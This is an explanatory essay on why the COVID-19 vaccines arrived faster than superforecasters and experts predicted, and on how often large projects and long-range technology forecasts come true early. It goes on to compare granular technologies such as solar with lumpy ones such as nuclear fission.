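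Both companies also used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine delivers the instructions for the spike, and the recipient's cells make it. Manufacturers could therefore start from the published sequence without growing the virus, and Moderna settled its design within two days. No regulator had ever approved an mRNA vaccine, although researchers had been working on them for about 30 years.

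Shortening the trials saved most of the remaining time. In phase 1, researchers give a vaccine to a few dozen volunteers to check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they give it to several hundred to study the immune response. In phase 3, they give either the vaccine or a placebo to thousands of people and count who falls ill. A company normally finishes one phase, analyses the results and raises more money before it starts the next.

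In 2020 the companies ran all three phases but overlapped them. Moderna began phase 2 in May, while phase 1 was still running, and phase 3 in July, before phase 2 had finished. Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, combined neighbouring phases into single trials. Moderna also ran some of its animal tests during the first human trial instead of before it. Regulators reviewed data as they came in rather than waiting for a complete application.

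The companies did shorten how long they followed participants before applying. The FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants before granting an emergency authorisation. It waited for about six months of data before giving Pfizer's vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021.

Overlapping the trial phases is mainly a financial gamble. If a vaccine fails in phase 1, the company has wasted what it spent preparing for phases 2 and 3. Manufacturing at risk is a bigger financial gamble. The company makes millions of doses before it knows whether the vaccine works, and throws them away if it doesn't.

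Governments took over much of this risk. The US government set up Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. In July it gave Moderna another $472 million as phase 3 began, and agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. Pfizer took no US government money for development, so it would have borne the cost of failure, but the order guaranteed it a buyer. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Center for Global Development, counted 235 vaccine candidates that September. Ten of them had more than $400 million in outside funding or orders for more than 100 million doses.

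The pandemic itself sped up the last step. A vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it reduces the rate of illness compared with a placebo. In Pfizer's final analysis, 8 of about 18,000 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 of about 18,000 given a placebo, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent.

Pfizer planned to run its final analysis after 164 cases, not after a set number of months. Fewer than one in a hundred people in the placebo group caught the disease during the trial, but that was enough because infections were surging that autumn. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have taken about ten times as long to collect its cases. Researchers testing Ebola vaccines in Liberia in 2015 could not measure efficacy because the outbreak ended too soon.

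### The superforecasters' 9 per cent

The most quoted forecast came from Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by people it calls superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the forecasts, says in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* that superforecasters qualified by placing in the most accurate 1 or 2 per cent of entrants in government-funded forecasting tournaments or, later, by ranking near the top of the company's public site.

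The company asked when the United States would have distributed enough FDA-approved doses to vaccinate 25 million people. On 25 May 2020 the superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance of this happening by the end of March 2021, as Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported. They gave a 34 per cent chance of it happening by the end of September 2021 and 63 per cent by the end of March 2022.

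The first vaccines needed two doses per person, so the threshold was 50 million doses. The United States passed it at the start of February 2021, and had distributed 57.5 million doses by 4 February, according to Reuters' *57.4 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines distributed, 35.2 million administered* (2021).

Good Judgment grades its forecasters with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2, for a complete miss. Scored on the four periods above, the forecast of 25 May gets

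(1 − 0.09)² + 0.25² + 0.29² + 0.37² ≈ 1.11.

A forecaster with no information who gave each period a 25 per cent chance would have scored 0.75. The company treats any score above 0.6 as confidence in the wrong outcome.

That score covers a single day. The company averages scores over the life of a question, and the superforecasters later changed their forecasts. Saloni Dattani, then a doctoral student and herself a forecaster, followed their estimates in two articles for UnHerd. In late April 2020 the superforecasters gave a 5 per cent chance of success by the end of March 2021. They raised it to 49 per cent in August, 70 per cent in September and 98 per cent in December.

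The same people forecast other parts of the pandemic well. In early February 2020 they gave a 77 per cent chance that the world would have more than 100,000 cases by 20 March, and it had 266,000. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) scored the company's forecasts on nine questions about reopening, such as when baseball or American football would resume, and eight of them scored better than 0.2. The review left out the vaccine questions. So a general lack of forecasting skill doesn't seem to have been the problem, though the company chose which forecasts to review, so they are not a neutral sample.

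The climb from 5 to 98 per cent resembles the International Energy Agency's repeated upward revisions for solar, but it is much weaker evidence of bias. Wherever forecasts start, they have to end near 100 per cent if the event happens. If a good forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of 100 events, about five will happen, and the forecasts for those five will all climb in this way. Dattani makes a more specific criticism in UnHerd (2020), asking whether the superforecasters should have expected the continued spread of the virus and the good early trial results that raised their estimates.

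### Surveys of experts and pooled forecasts

Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in late June 2020, mostly Canadian academics, with a median of 25 years' experience. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones, and McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* lists the averages. The specialists also estimated a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would fail to show efficacy.

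For *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu ran monthly surveys from June to September 2020. They recruited 10 experts in relevant sciences and 11 people who ranked in the top 1 per cent on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each participant drew a probability curve over possible dates, and the researchers averaged the curves with equal weights.

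McDonnell and colleagues published their forecast in October. They contacted 80 vaccine experts and interviewed the 16 who agreed. They turned the answers into probabilities that each type of vaccine would pass each phase, then simulated the whole field of candidates thousands of times. Their milestone was stricter than the others because it required a full or conditional licence from a stringent regulator, such as those in the United States, the EU or Japan, and excluded emergency authorisation. They put the chance of such a licence at less than 2 per cent in 2020, 50 per cent by the end of April 2021 and 85 per cent by the end of 2021.

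Metaculus' *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)* gives 8 September 2021 as the middle estimate, based on 138 forecasts, of when 10 million people would have received a vaccine.

The table gives the central forecast for each question. The date for the superforecasters comes from interpolating between the probabilities they gave.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Central forecast | What happened |
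|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 25 May 2020 | Doses for 25 million people distributed in the US | about January 2022 | early February 2021 |
| Kane and colleagues, late June | First large trial reports results | March 2021 | November 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, late June | Available to people at highest risk in the US or Canada | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, late June | Available to the general public there | September or October 2021 | April 2021 |
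| McAndrew and colleagues, 30 June | Approved or authorised in the US or EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| McAndrew and colleagues, September | Emergency authorisation in the US | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| McDonnell and colleagues, October | Full or conditional licence | end of April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Metaculus, undated | 10 million people vaccinated | September 2021 | January 2021 |

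Every central forecast put the arrival of the vaccines between one and eleven months too late. Most forecasters expected the remaining work to take roughly twice as long as it did.

The ranges around these forecasts differ more in quality. The pooled forecast of 30 June had an 80 per cent range from November 2020 to August 2022, which includes the true date. But all three milestones in Kane and colleagues' survey arrived before the specialists' average "soonest" date. For the first large trial to report, for example, that date was December 2020, and Pfizer reported on 9 November.

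On 21 December 2020, about two months after the Center for Global Development published its forecast, the EU granted a COVID-19 vaccine a conditional licence. The forecast had put the chance of a licence that early at less than 2 per cent. Its definition excluded emergency authorisations but included licences with conditions, so the EU's licence counts. Scoring the forecast against the FDA's full approval in August 2021 instead would make it look better than it was, with a 50 per cent date only slightly early.

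The forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In August 2020, McAndrew and colleagues' participants expected an efficacy of about 50 per cent for a vaccine with emergency authorisation and 66 or 67 per cent for one that went through the standard process, evidently because they thought speed would reduce quality. In August they predicted that the FDA would give a vaccine standard approval in July 2021, and in September they predicted October 2021. The actual date fell between the two.

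These eight rows are far from eight independent tests. They all concern the same few vaccines in the same year, so one piece of good luck in the trials would have made every forecast too late. The forecasts were late partly because they allowed for real risks that happened not to materialise. AstraZeneca paused its trial in September and Johnson & Johnson paused its own in October, both because participants had fallen ill. CureVac reported in 2021 that its mRNA vaccine was only about 48 per cent effective.

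### Authorisation and wide supply

Public officials' forecasts were closer. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half, which meant between March and September 2021. On 12 May, according to a timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*, he still estimated one or two years. By late May he saw a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of 2020.

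Authorisation came at least three months sooner than Fauci's forecast of 12 to 18 months. His forecast was right for wide supply, because every American adult became eligible for vaccination on 19 April 2021, 13 months after he made it. His late May forecast was right about authorisation. In *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, Law (2020) interviewed the superforecaster Steve Roth, who thought that forecast unrealistic and mid-2021 more likely.

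The specialists' guess of September or October 2021 for the general public also looks better if "available to the general public" loosely means that half the public has been vaccinated. Between 105 and 115 million Americans, about a third of the population, were fully vaccinated by the end of April 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many people will have been fully vaccinated against COVID-19* (2021). By the end of June the number was around 160 million, nearly half, so by this definition the specialists' guess was only about two months too late. However, many Americans who could have been vaccinated by June chose not to be, so the count measured willingness as well as supply.

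Outside the richest countries, supply was slower, but still faster than the Center for Global Development's model had predicted. With it, McDonnell and colleagues estimated that the world would not have enough doses for its 50 million health workers until late 2021 or early 2022, or enough for everyone until September 2023. But by early February 2021, people around the world had received about 100 million doses of several vaccines. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had made about 11 billion doses, roughly two-thirds of the number needed to give everyone two. A likely reason supply beat the forecast is that the companies expanded their factories during the trials.

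The people in charge, by contrast, were too optimistic. Operation Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but the United States had distributed 49.9 million by the end of that month, according to a Reuters report of 1 February 2021. AstraZeneca and Oxford University expected to make 30 million doses for Britain by September 2020, according to *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies* (2020). Britain did not give its first dose of their vaccine until January 2021. President Trump suggested in a September debate that a vaccine could arrive before the election on 3 November, according to CTV News' *COVID-19 vaccine for general public unlikely before fall 2021*, but Pfizer announced its result six days after the vote.

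The vaccines were late by the government's own target for doses, so the planning fallacy affected even the best-known project that finished early.

### Whether forecasters relied on peacetime base rates

McAndrew and colleagues suspect that their participants relied on the records of vaccines developed through the standard process. Dattani thinks the superforecasters anchored on development times from "peacetime", and that statements by experts trying to manage expectations also swayed them. This is plausible, but both inferred it from the forecast dates being too late, and neither tested it.

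If the forecasters did rely on base rates, they relied on them much less than the outside view requires. A forecast based only on the average of Pronker and colleagues' cases would have put the vaccine in 2030. Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting a guess gives an earlier date. If the class average is 10 years, an optimistic expert guesses one year, and the correlation between such guesses and outcomes is an implausibly high 0.9, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = 1.9 years, or late 2021. Any correlation below one gives a forecast longer than one year, and even one year would have been slightly too long.

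The forecasts erred by using earlier vaccines as their reference class. Most of the ten years an ordinary vaccine takes goes to raising money, waiting between phases, recruiting volunteers, waiting for enough of them to fall ill, and building a factory. By mid-2020, governments had removed or overlapped much of this, so earlier timelines described a different process. Forecasters had public evidence of the change, and by the end of July they could also see that two phase 3 trials had begun.

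The forecasters of 2020 would have done better to use emergency vaccines as their reference class. When a new pandemic flu strain appeared in April 2009, the FDA approved vaccines by September, although manufacturers only had to put a new strain into an existing product. The World Health Organization declared Ebola an emergency in August 2014, and within a year a trial in Guinea had shown that a vaccine worked, though it wasn't licensed until 2019. The SARS outbreak of 2003 and the Zika outbreak of 2016 faded, and no vaccine for either disease reached the market. These cases suggest that researchers could show a vaccine worked in about a year, provided that the disease kept spreading. But four cases are few, and they are much easier to pick now than they were in May 2020.

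Forecasters may also have misjudged the odds because they thought about one vaccine at a time. Many small risks can make a single project late, but the world needed only one of many candidates to succeed. If each of ten well-funded candidates has an independent one in ten chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If each has a one in four chance, it is 94 per cent. The true odds were lower because the candidates were not independent. Most of them targeted the same spike protein and would have failed together if it had been the wrong target.

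McDonnell and colleagues allowed for links between similar vaccines and put the chance that every candidate would fail at less than 1 per cent, or nearly 20 per cent with the experts' more pessimistic answers. Their model still predicted too late a date for the first vaccine, because it relied on the experts' estimates of how long each phase would take. Before asking for those estimates, the researchers had shown the experts historical durations and success rates, on the theory that people adjust a given number better than they invent one. This is standard advice for taking the outside view, but it may have kept the answers too close to the past.

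Some forecasters did better by looking at the details of the case. In August 2020 Dattani listed the reasons for optimism. Most patients cleared the virus without help, it mutated slowly, funding was at a record level and infections were common enough for quick trials. She gave a 58 per cent chance that the 25 million doses would arrive between October 2020 and March 2021, while the superforecasters gave it 49 per cent. Her forecast has a Brier score of about 0.28. She also wrote that she had told friends in May to expect emergency authorisation by the end of the year, but that forecast was private and cannot be checked.

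The inside view did better here, but a forecaster couldn't have known in advance that it would. The officials who promised 300 million doses by January also reasoned from the details of the project, and they were too optimistic. *Lessons from covid predictions*, a forecaster's review of their own mistakes on other questions about the pandemic, recommends making every forecast with at least two models and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. In May 2020, a forecaster following this advice would have combined a slow estimate from past vaccines with a fast one from the trial schedules. The combined forecast would probably have put the chance of a vaccine by March 2021 well above 9 per cent, while leaving substantial probability for later dates.

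### The decades before 2020

The COVID-19 vaccines relied on research that began well before the pandemic. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that stops mRNA from provoking harmful inflammation. The method for holding the spike protein in shape came from research on MERS and related viruses. The vaccine took 15 years if the count starts in 2005, or eight if it starts with the MERS outbreak in 2012. People often describe the vaccines as ten years' work done in 11 months, which leaves out much of this earlier research.

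The older records leave out similar work, though. The ten-year average starts when a company begins laboratory and animal tests on a particular vaccine, so it excludes the basic research. Scientists had grown the mumps virus in the laboratory by 1945, and US regulators had licensed an earlier, weaker mumps vaccine in 1948, so Hilleman's five-year effort built on almost two decades of other people's work. Canadian scientists had designed the Ebola vaccine that "took five years" about a decade before the 2014 epidemic. If both are counted from the start of work on the specific product, the COVID-19 vaccines still took nearly four years less than the mumps vaccine.

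Regulators also authorised two other kinds of vaccine within the same twelve months, so the speed did not depend entirely on mRNA. Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the spike gene, on 30 December 2020. At about the same time, China approved a vaccine from the state company Sinopharm that uses killed virus, a technique more than a century old. Since a vaccine made by an old method was approved only a few weeks after the first mRNA vaccine, public money, overlapping trials and widespread infection probably explain more of the speed than mRNA does.

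The choice of starting date affects the comparison with ten years, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong. By May 2020 the mRNA research and the work on MERS had been published for years, and Moderna's vaccine had been in human trials for two months. The superforecasters still expected the doses to take until about the beginning of 2022.

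## How often technologies and large projects arrive early

The Human Genome Project, solar power and the COVID-19 vaccines are well known partly because they beat expectations, so they can't show how often technologies arrive early. A base rate needs cases collected without regard to how they turned out. Flyvbjerg has collected records of thousands of large projects, and several research teams have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Most of the projects ran late or over budget, and nearly two-thirds of the long-range forecasts in the most detailed study were wrong or badly timed. By a rough estimate, one forecast in ten came true clearly early.

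### Projects against their own budgets

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) summarises Flyvbjerg's earlier data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than planned, and railways exceeded their budgets by about 45 per cent on average. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) gives the same nine-in-ten figure for megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more. The Channel Tunnel cost 80 per cent more than planned after inflation, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400 per cent more.

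The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. It now covers projects such as IT systems and solar farms as well as bridges and power stations, and this wider mix has a better record on cost alone, with 47.9 per cent of projects meeting or beating their budget. But only 8.5 per cent met or beat both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

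The 8.5 per cent, often quoted as the share of projects that go to plan, includes projects that finished exactly on time as well as those that finished early, so at most 8.5 per cent finished early without overspending. By NHGRI's figures, the Human Genome Project would be one of these early projects. Some of the 52 per cent that overspent may also have finished early because they paid to speed up the work, but the published totals don't show how many.

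Average overruns vary enormously by type of project. The table gives a selection from the book.

| Type of project | Mean cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
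| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

Fewer than one in five IT projects went over budget by half or more, but those overruns were so large that the average overrun for all IT projects is nearly as high as for dams. Flyvbjerg attributes the ranking of project types largely to how much of a project consists of repeated, identical units.

Solar's place at the bottom is a separate achievement from beating the International Energy Agency's projections. A developer who prices a solar farm shortly before building it already knows roughly what panels cost. Staying within that budget shows that the farm was easy to build, but not whether anyone foresaw cheap panels ten years earlier.

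Critics object that Flyvbjerg's sample isn't random, because he included every project for which he could obtain records. He has argued that this makes projects look more successful than they are, since managers share records more readily when a project went well. Critics also object that outsiders can't easily check this, because he hasn't published the full database.

Researchers also dispute whether to measure overruns from the decision to build, as Flyvbjerg does. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in *Transportation Research Part A* in 2018 that sponsors often change a design after that decision, so part of the "overrun" pays for a different project. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the estimate made at the decision to build is the right one to test because decision-makers relied on it.

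Studies also disagree about average cost overruns, and *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) attributes most of the difference to whether the researchers adjusted for inflation. According to the same study, any one country may do much better or worse than the worldwide average.

If the critics are right, more than 8.5 per cent of projects met their targets. But the objections mostly concern cost, and none suggests that large projects often finish early.

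### Forecasts that came true by a deadline

Old forecasts are harder to score than budgets. Arriving at all, arriving on time and arriving early are three different results, but many studies report only whether a technology existed by the forecast date.

The most famous list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" that had materialised to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had materialised.

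The panel judged about 45 of the 100 forecasts correct. It gave high marks to the forecasts of business use of computers and television broadcast from satellites, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright suggested that this field was easier to predict because falling costs and rising performance in computing were already visible in 1967.

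The futurist Andy Hines later regraded the list and judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25 were close.

Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) accepted Albright's scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. In *The Year 2000*, they wrote that others rated each innovation very likely, and that they themselves probably agreed for 90 to 95 per cent of the list. That could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they gave 90 to 95 of them a good chance.

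A second list in the book helps to settle it. Kahn and Wiener described its 25 innovations as less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". That range goes up to five to one, or 83 per cent, so they must have put the innovations on the main list above that. On either reading they were overconfident, and Muehlhauser thinks hugely so. He notes, as a possible defence, that they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

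None of this shows how many innovations arrived early, because one that appeared in 1970 could get the same rating as one that appeared in 1999. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that informed people expected these innovations "usually long before" 2000, so one that arrived in the late 1990s might have been late by that standard.

A study of military technology has the same limitation, but the forecasts it covers scored much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed and could give partial credit. The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

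Kott and Perconti set a fairly low bar for counting a forecast as true. A working system had to have passed its tests, or be on sale or in experimental use, in any technologically developed country by 2020 "or earlier". They also turned hedged statements, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, into plain predictions. Some of the statements contradicted each other. For example, one was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft at all.

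### Forecasts scored on timing

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked for the date of each forecast event, which is needed to tell whether it came early or late. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast made in 1970 for 2000, the range is 1991 to 2009.

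By this rule, the Human Genome Project was on time. In 1990 its planners promised a sequence in 2005, which gives a window of four and a half years either side, and it arrived less than three years early. The COVID-19 vaccines were early by the same rule. In May 2020 the superforecasters' central forecast was that doses for 25 million people would arrive in about 20 months, which gives a window of six months either side, and they arrived 11 months early.

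Fye and his colleagues checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and those looking further ahead succeeded 14 per cent of the time. Forecasts were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. A larger follow-up in 2012 collected 2,279 forecasts and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than expert opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

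Open Philanthropy then paid one of the team to study only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 per cent) succeeded. Unlike in the earlier studies, accuracy did not fall as the horizon lengthened.

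The studies are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | panel judged that it had materialised by 2000 | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | working system by 2020 or earlier | 76% (average score) |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | up to 10 years; longer | within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
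| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 years or more | within 30% of the horizon | 37% |

The choice of documents matters as much as the method. In Mullins's sample, 68 per cent of the forecasts in a NASA study succeeded, compared with 16 per cent in a 1964 expert survey by the RAND Corporation. Forecasts from the same document share authors and assumptions, so the sample's 435 forecasts are closer to 16 independent tests than to 435.

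### Counting the early ones

Mullins does not report how many events came early, but her tables allow an estimate. She left out 12 forecasts with extreme timing errors. Of the 423 that remained, 152 succeeded. Another 84 events happened, but too far from the predicted date to count as successes. The other 187, or 44 per cent, had not happened.

Mullins found that the forecasts in her sample were equally likely to be too early or too late. If the 84 mistimed events split evenly, 42 arrived early, which is 10 per cent of all forecasts. If all 84 had arrived early, the share would be 20 per cent.

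An even split between early and late events makes lateness look rarer than it was, because a forecast has a timing error only if the event happened. A technology predicted for 1990 that still doesn't exist has no arrival date to compare. Adding the 187 wrong forecasts to the late half of the mistimed events gives about 54 per cent that were late or wrong, while 10 per cent were clearly early. But some of the 187 weren't about dates, such as a forecast that a country's economy would grow by 4 per cent a year when it grew by 3 per cent.

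Only about a third of the events that experts predicted in the RAND survey had happened, the lowest share among the large groups in the sample. Those that did happen came about six years sooner than predicted, on average, so someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that experts are too cautious. The low share conflicts with the finding by Fye and colleagues that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when, although a single document is weak evidence against it.

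Some of the recorded early arrivals weren't real. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a 1975 forecast of which antennas would make up NASA's deep-space stations in 1985. Those antennas were already in place in 1972, so Mullins's method recorded an error of 13 years. The forecast was probably meant to describe the stations in 1985, not to predict a new development. Mullins mentions a similar case in the RAND survey, which predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942. Her team assumed it had misunderstood the forecast.

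Open Philanthropy also found forecasts that can't be classed as early or late. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which was correct but gives no arrival date. The organisation advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, which it funded, and more generally found that little can be learned from old forecasts. Most are vague, few state how confident the forecaster was, and it is usually impossible to tell which were easy to get right.

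### Why the two records differ

The project data are based on planners' promises, which were mostly too optimistic, as the planning fallacy predicts. Most of the technology forecasts came from people who weren't promoting a project, such as United Nations statisticians and think-tank researchers. When the events they predicted did happen, they came early about as often as late.

Each record also leaves out some failures. A comparison of planned and final costs needs a finished project, so it misses abandoned ones. The curriculum teams that Fox remembered would look much better in such a database, because it would omit the 40 per cent that never finished. The forecasting studies include failed forecasts, but only those precise enough to check.

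Technologies that nobody forecast appear in neither. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their work and of the field, and recommend studying it. The gap could be large. By about 2017, four of the breakthroughs that the magazine *Technology Review* had picked in advance had reached annual sales of more than $10 billion, as had eight technologies it had not picked. An unforecast technology isn't strictly an early arrival, since it has no forecast to beat, but it surprises people at least as much. Any count based on published forecasts therefore understates how often technology moves faster than people expect.

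The figures also describe forecasts rather than technologies, and one technology can have many forecasts. Solar modules reached the US government's 1975 cost target 24 years late but beat almost every projection made in 2010. Anyone counting how many technologies arrived early would have to choose which of those forecasts to use for solar, and nobody has made such a count.

The best estimate from these studies is that about one in ten dated, long-range forecasts by outsiders comes true clearly early, though anything from a few per cent to 20 per cent would fit the evidence. If Flyvbjerg's data are representative, fewer than 8.5 per cent of large projects finish ahead of their own schedules and within their own budgets. Nobody has published the exact share.

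The estimate also depends on how far ahead of forecast an event has to come to count as early. Under the 30 per cent rule, a technology forecast 30 years ahead can arrive nine years early and still count as on time. If one year is enough, the median errors Mullins reports mean that at most about 30 per cent of the forecast events could have come early.

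## What separates the early arrivals from the late ones

The difference that best fits the five cases is whether the method already worked. The Human Genome Project and solar power mostly required scaling up a working method, while researchers in fusion and quantum computing are still trying to get one working. The COVID-19 vaccines fit this only partly. The other explanations, which are small units, generous funding, competition, clear milestones and cautious forecasters, each fail to fit at least one case. The HIV vaccine and nuclear fission are useful further tests because each resembles an early arrival but fell short of forecasts.

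### Small units and complicated ones

Factories make solar panels by the hundred million, and the genome laboratories made tens of millions of short readings on interchangeable machines. ITER is a single machine that is still unfinished. People who make many copies of something get many chances to improve it, so the size of each unit may explain why some technologies arrived early and others late.

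Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies ranging from household equipment to power stations. They call technologies with small, cheap and numerous units granular, and those with large, expensive and few units lumpy. Granular technologies had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation. Building a bigger turbine adds capacity without giving its makers more practice, so the researchers also calculated learning rates for each doubling in the number of units, and unit size again accounted for about a third of the variation. Technologies with cheaper units also took less time to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of their market, but unit cost accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in that time.

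In a sample of 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for dams, nuclear plants and thermal plants, and to shrink with size for solar and wind farms. A bigger solar farm mostly has more of the same panels.

These correlations each involve only one factor, and they leave most of the variation unexplained. Cars are fairly small, but they spread slowly because they changed whole transport systems. Large units can get cheaper too. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that bigger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970.

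Quantum computing is the clearest exception among the five cases. Physical qubits are tiny and IBM added them on schedule, but for years adding more tended to make the errors worse.

Complexity may matter more than size. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies (12 of them, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation*, 2020). They attributed the differences to design complexity, which depends on how many parts a technology has and how strongly the parts affect one another, and customisation, which is how much each unit has to be adapted to its surroundings. They divided each feature into three levels, giving nine categories. Solar modules are in the simplest and most standardised category, which is the best for learning, and today's nuclear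 plants are in the most complex and customised one, which is the worst.

In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by whether replacing one part means other parts have to change. A phone will accept a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with much longer blades may fall down.

By this test an mRNA vaccine is simple, because Moderna could put the instructions for the spike protein into a design it already had. A tokamak is very complex, since a stronger magnet changes the plasma, the forces on the structure and the space left for shielding. Quantum chips are also complex, because qubits disturb their neighbours. Malhotra and Schmidt did not make these classifications, and it is easy to call a technology complex once it is late. They asked for measures of complexity that others could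 replicate.

A product can also be too simple to improve. Schmidt told Roberts that newer work, then unpublished, suggested that fast learning needs a fairly complicated manufacturing process. Making a stone axe takes about five steps, which leaves little to improve. Making a solar module takes hundreds, and manufacturers cut costs, for example, by slicing silicon thinner and wasting less of it.

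### Solar panels and fission plants

Solar cells and fission reactors both debuted in the 1950s, according to the IEA's *Accelerating clean energy innovation means tailoring R&D policy to technology scale*. Both generated electricity and received government money, but solar's costs then fell while fission's rose.

MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that, over 50 years of American reactor construction, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first. Changes in safety rules were only one of many causes. In the early 1970s, US officials expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104.

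Reactor builders have also had far less practice. The world has built fewer than 700 power reactors, so their number has doubled fewer than ten times since the first. It has built several billion solar panels, which is more than 30 doublings. Engineers also learn more slowly from reactors, because they have to wait for the next plant to try an improvement. A one-gigawatt solar farm can be running in under 18 months, according to Power Magazine. Matching a large reactor's yearly output would take about seven such farms, but developers can build them at the same time.

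Fission's history and risks complicate its comparison with solar. In 1985 fission supplied about 15 per cent of the world's electricity and solar almost none, so for decades fission was the more successful technology. Reactors also carry risks that solar panels don't, and regulators take those risks into account.

South Korea's experience suggests that large reactors can get cheaper to build with repetition. According to Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms*, the country usually built reactors in pairs, often with four to eight on one site, and a single utility designs, builds and owns them all. South Korea reported falling construction costs over several decades, though outsiders can't easily check the figures. If the figures are right, repetition matters more than size, and many Western reactors had too little repetition. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors*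 (2026) cites Vogtle in Georgia and Flamanville 3 in France, which opened about 7 and 12 years late, as evidence of the schedule risk of large, custom-designed plants.

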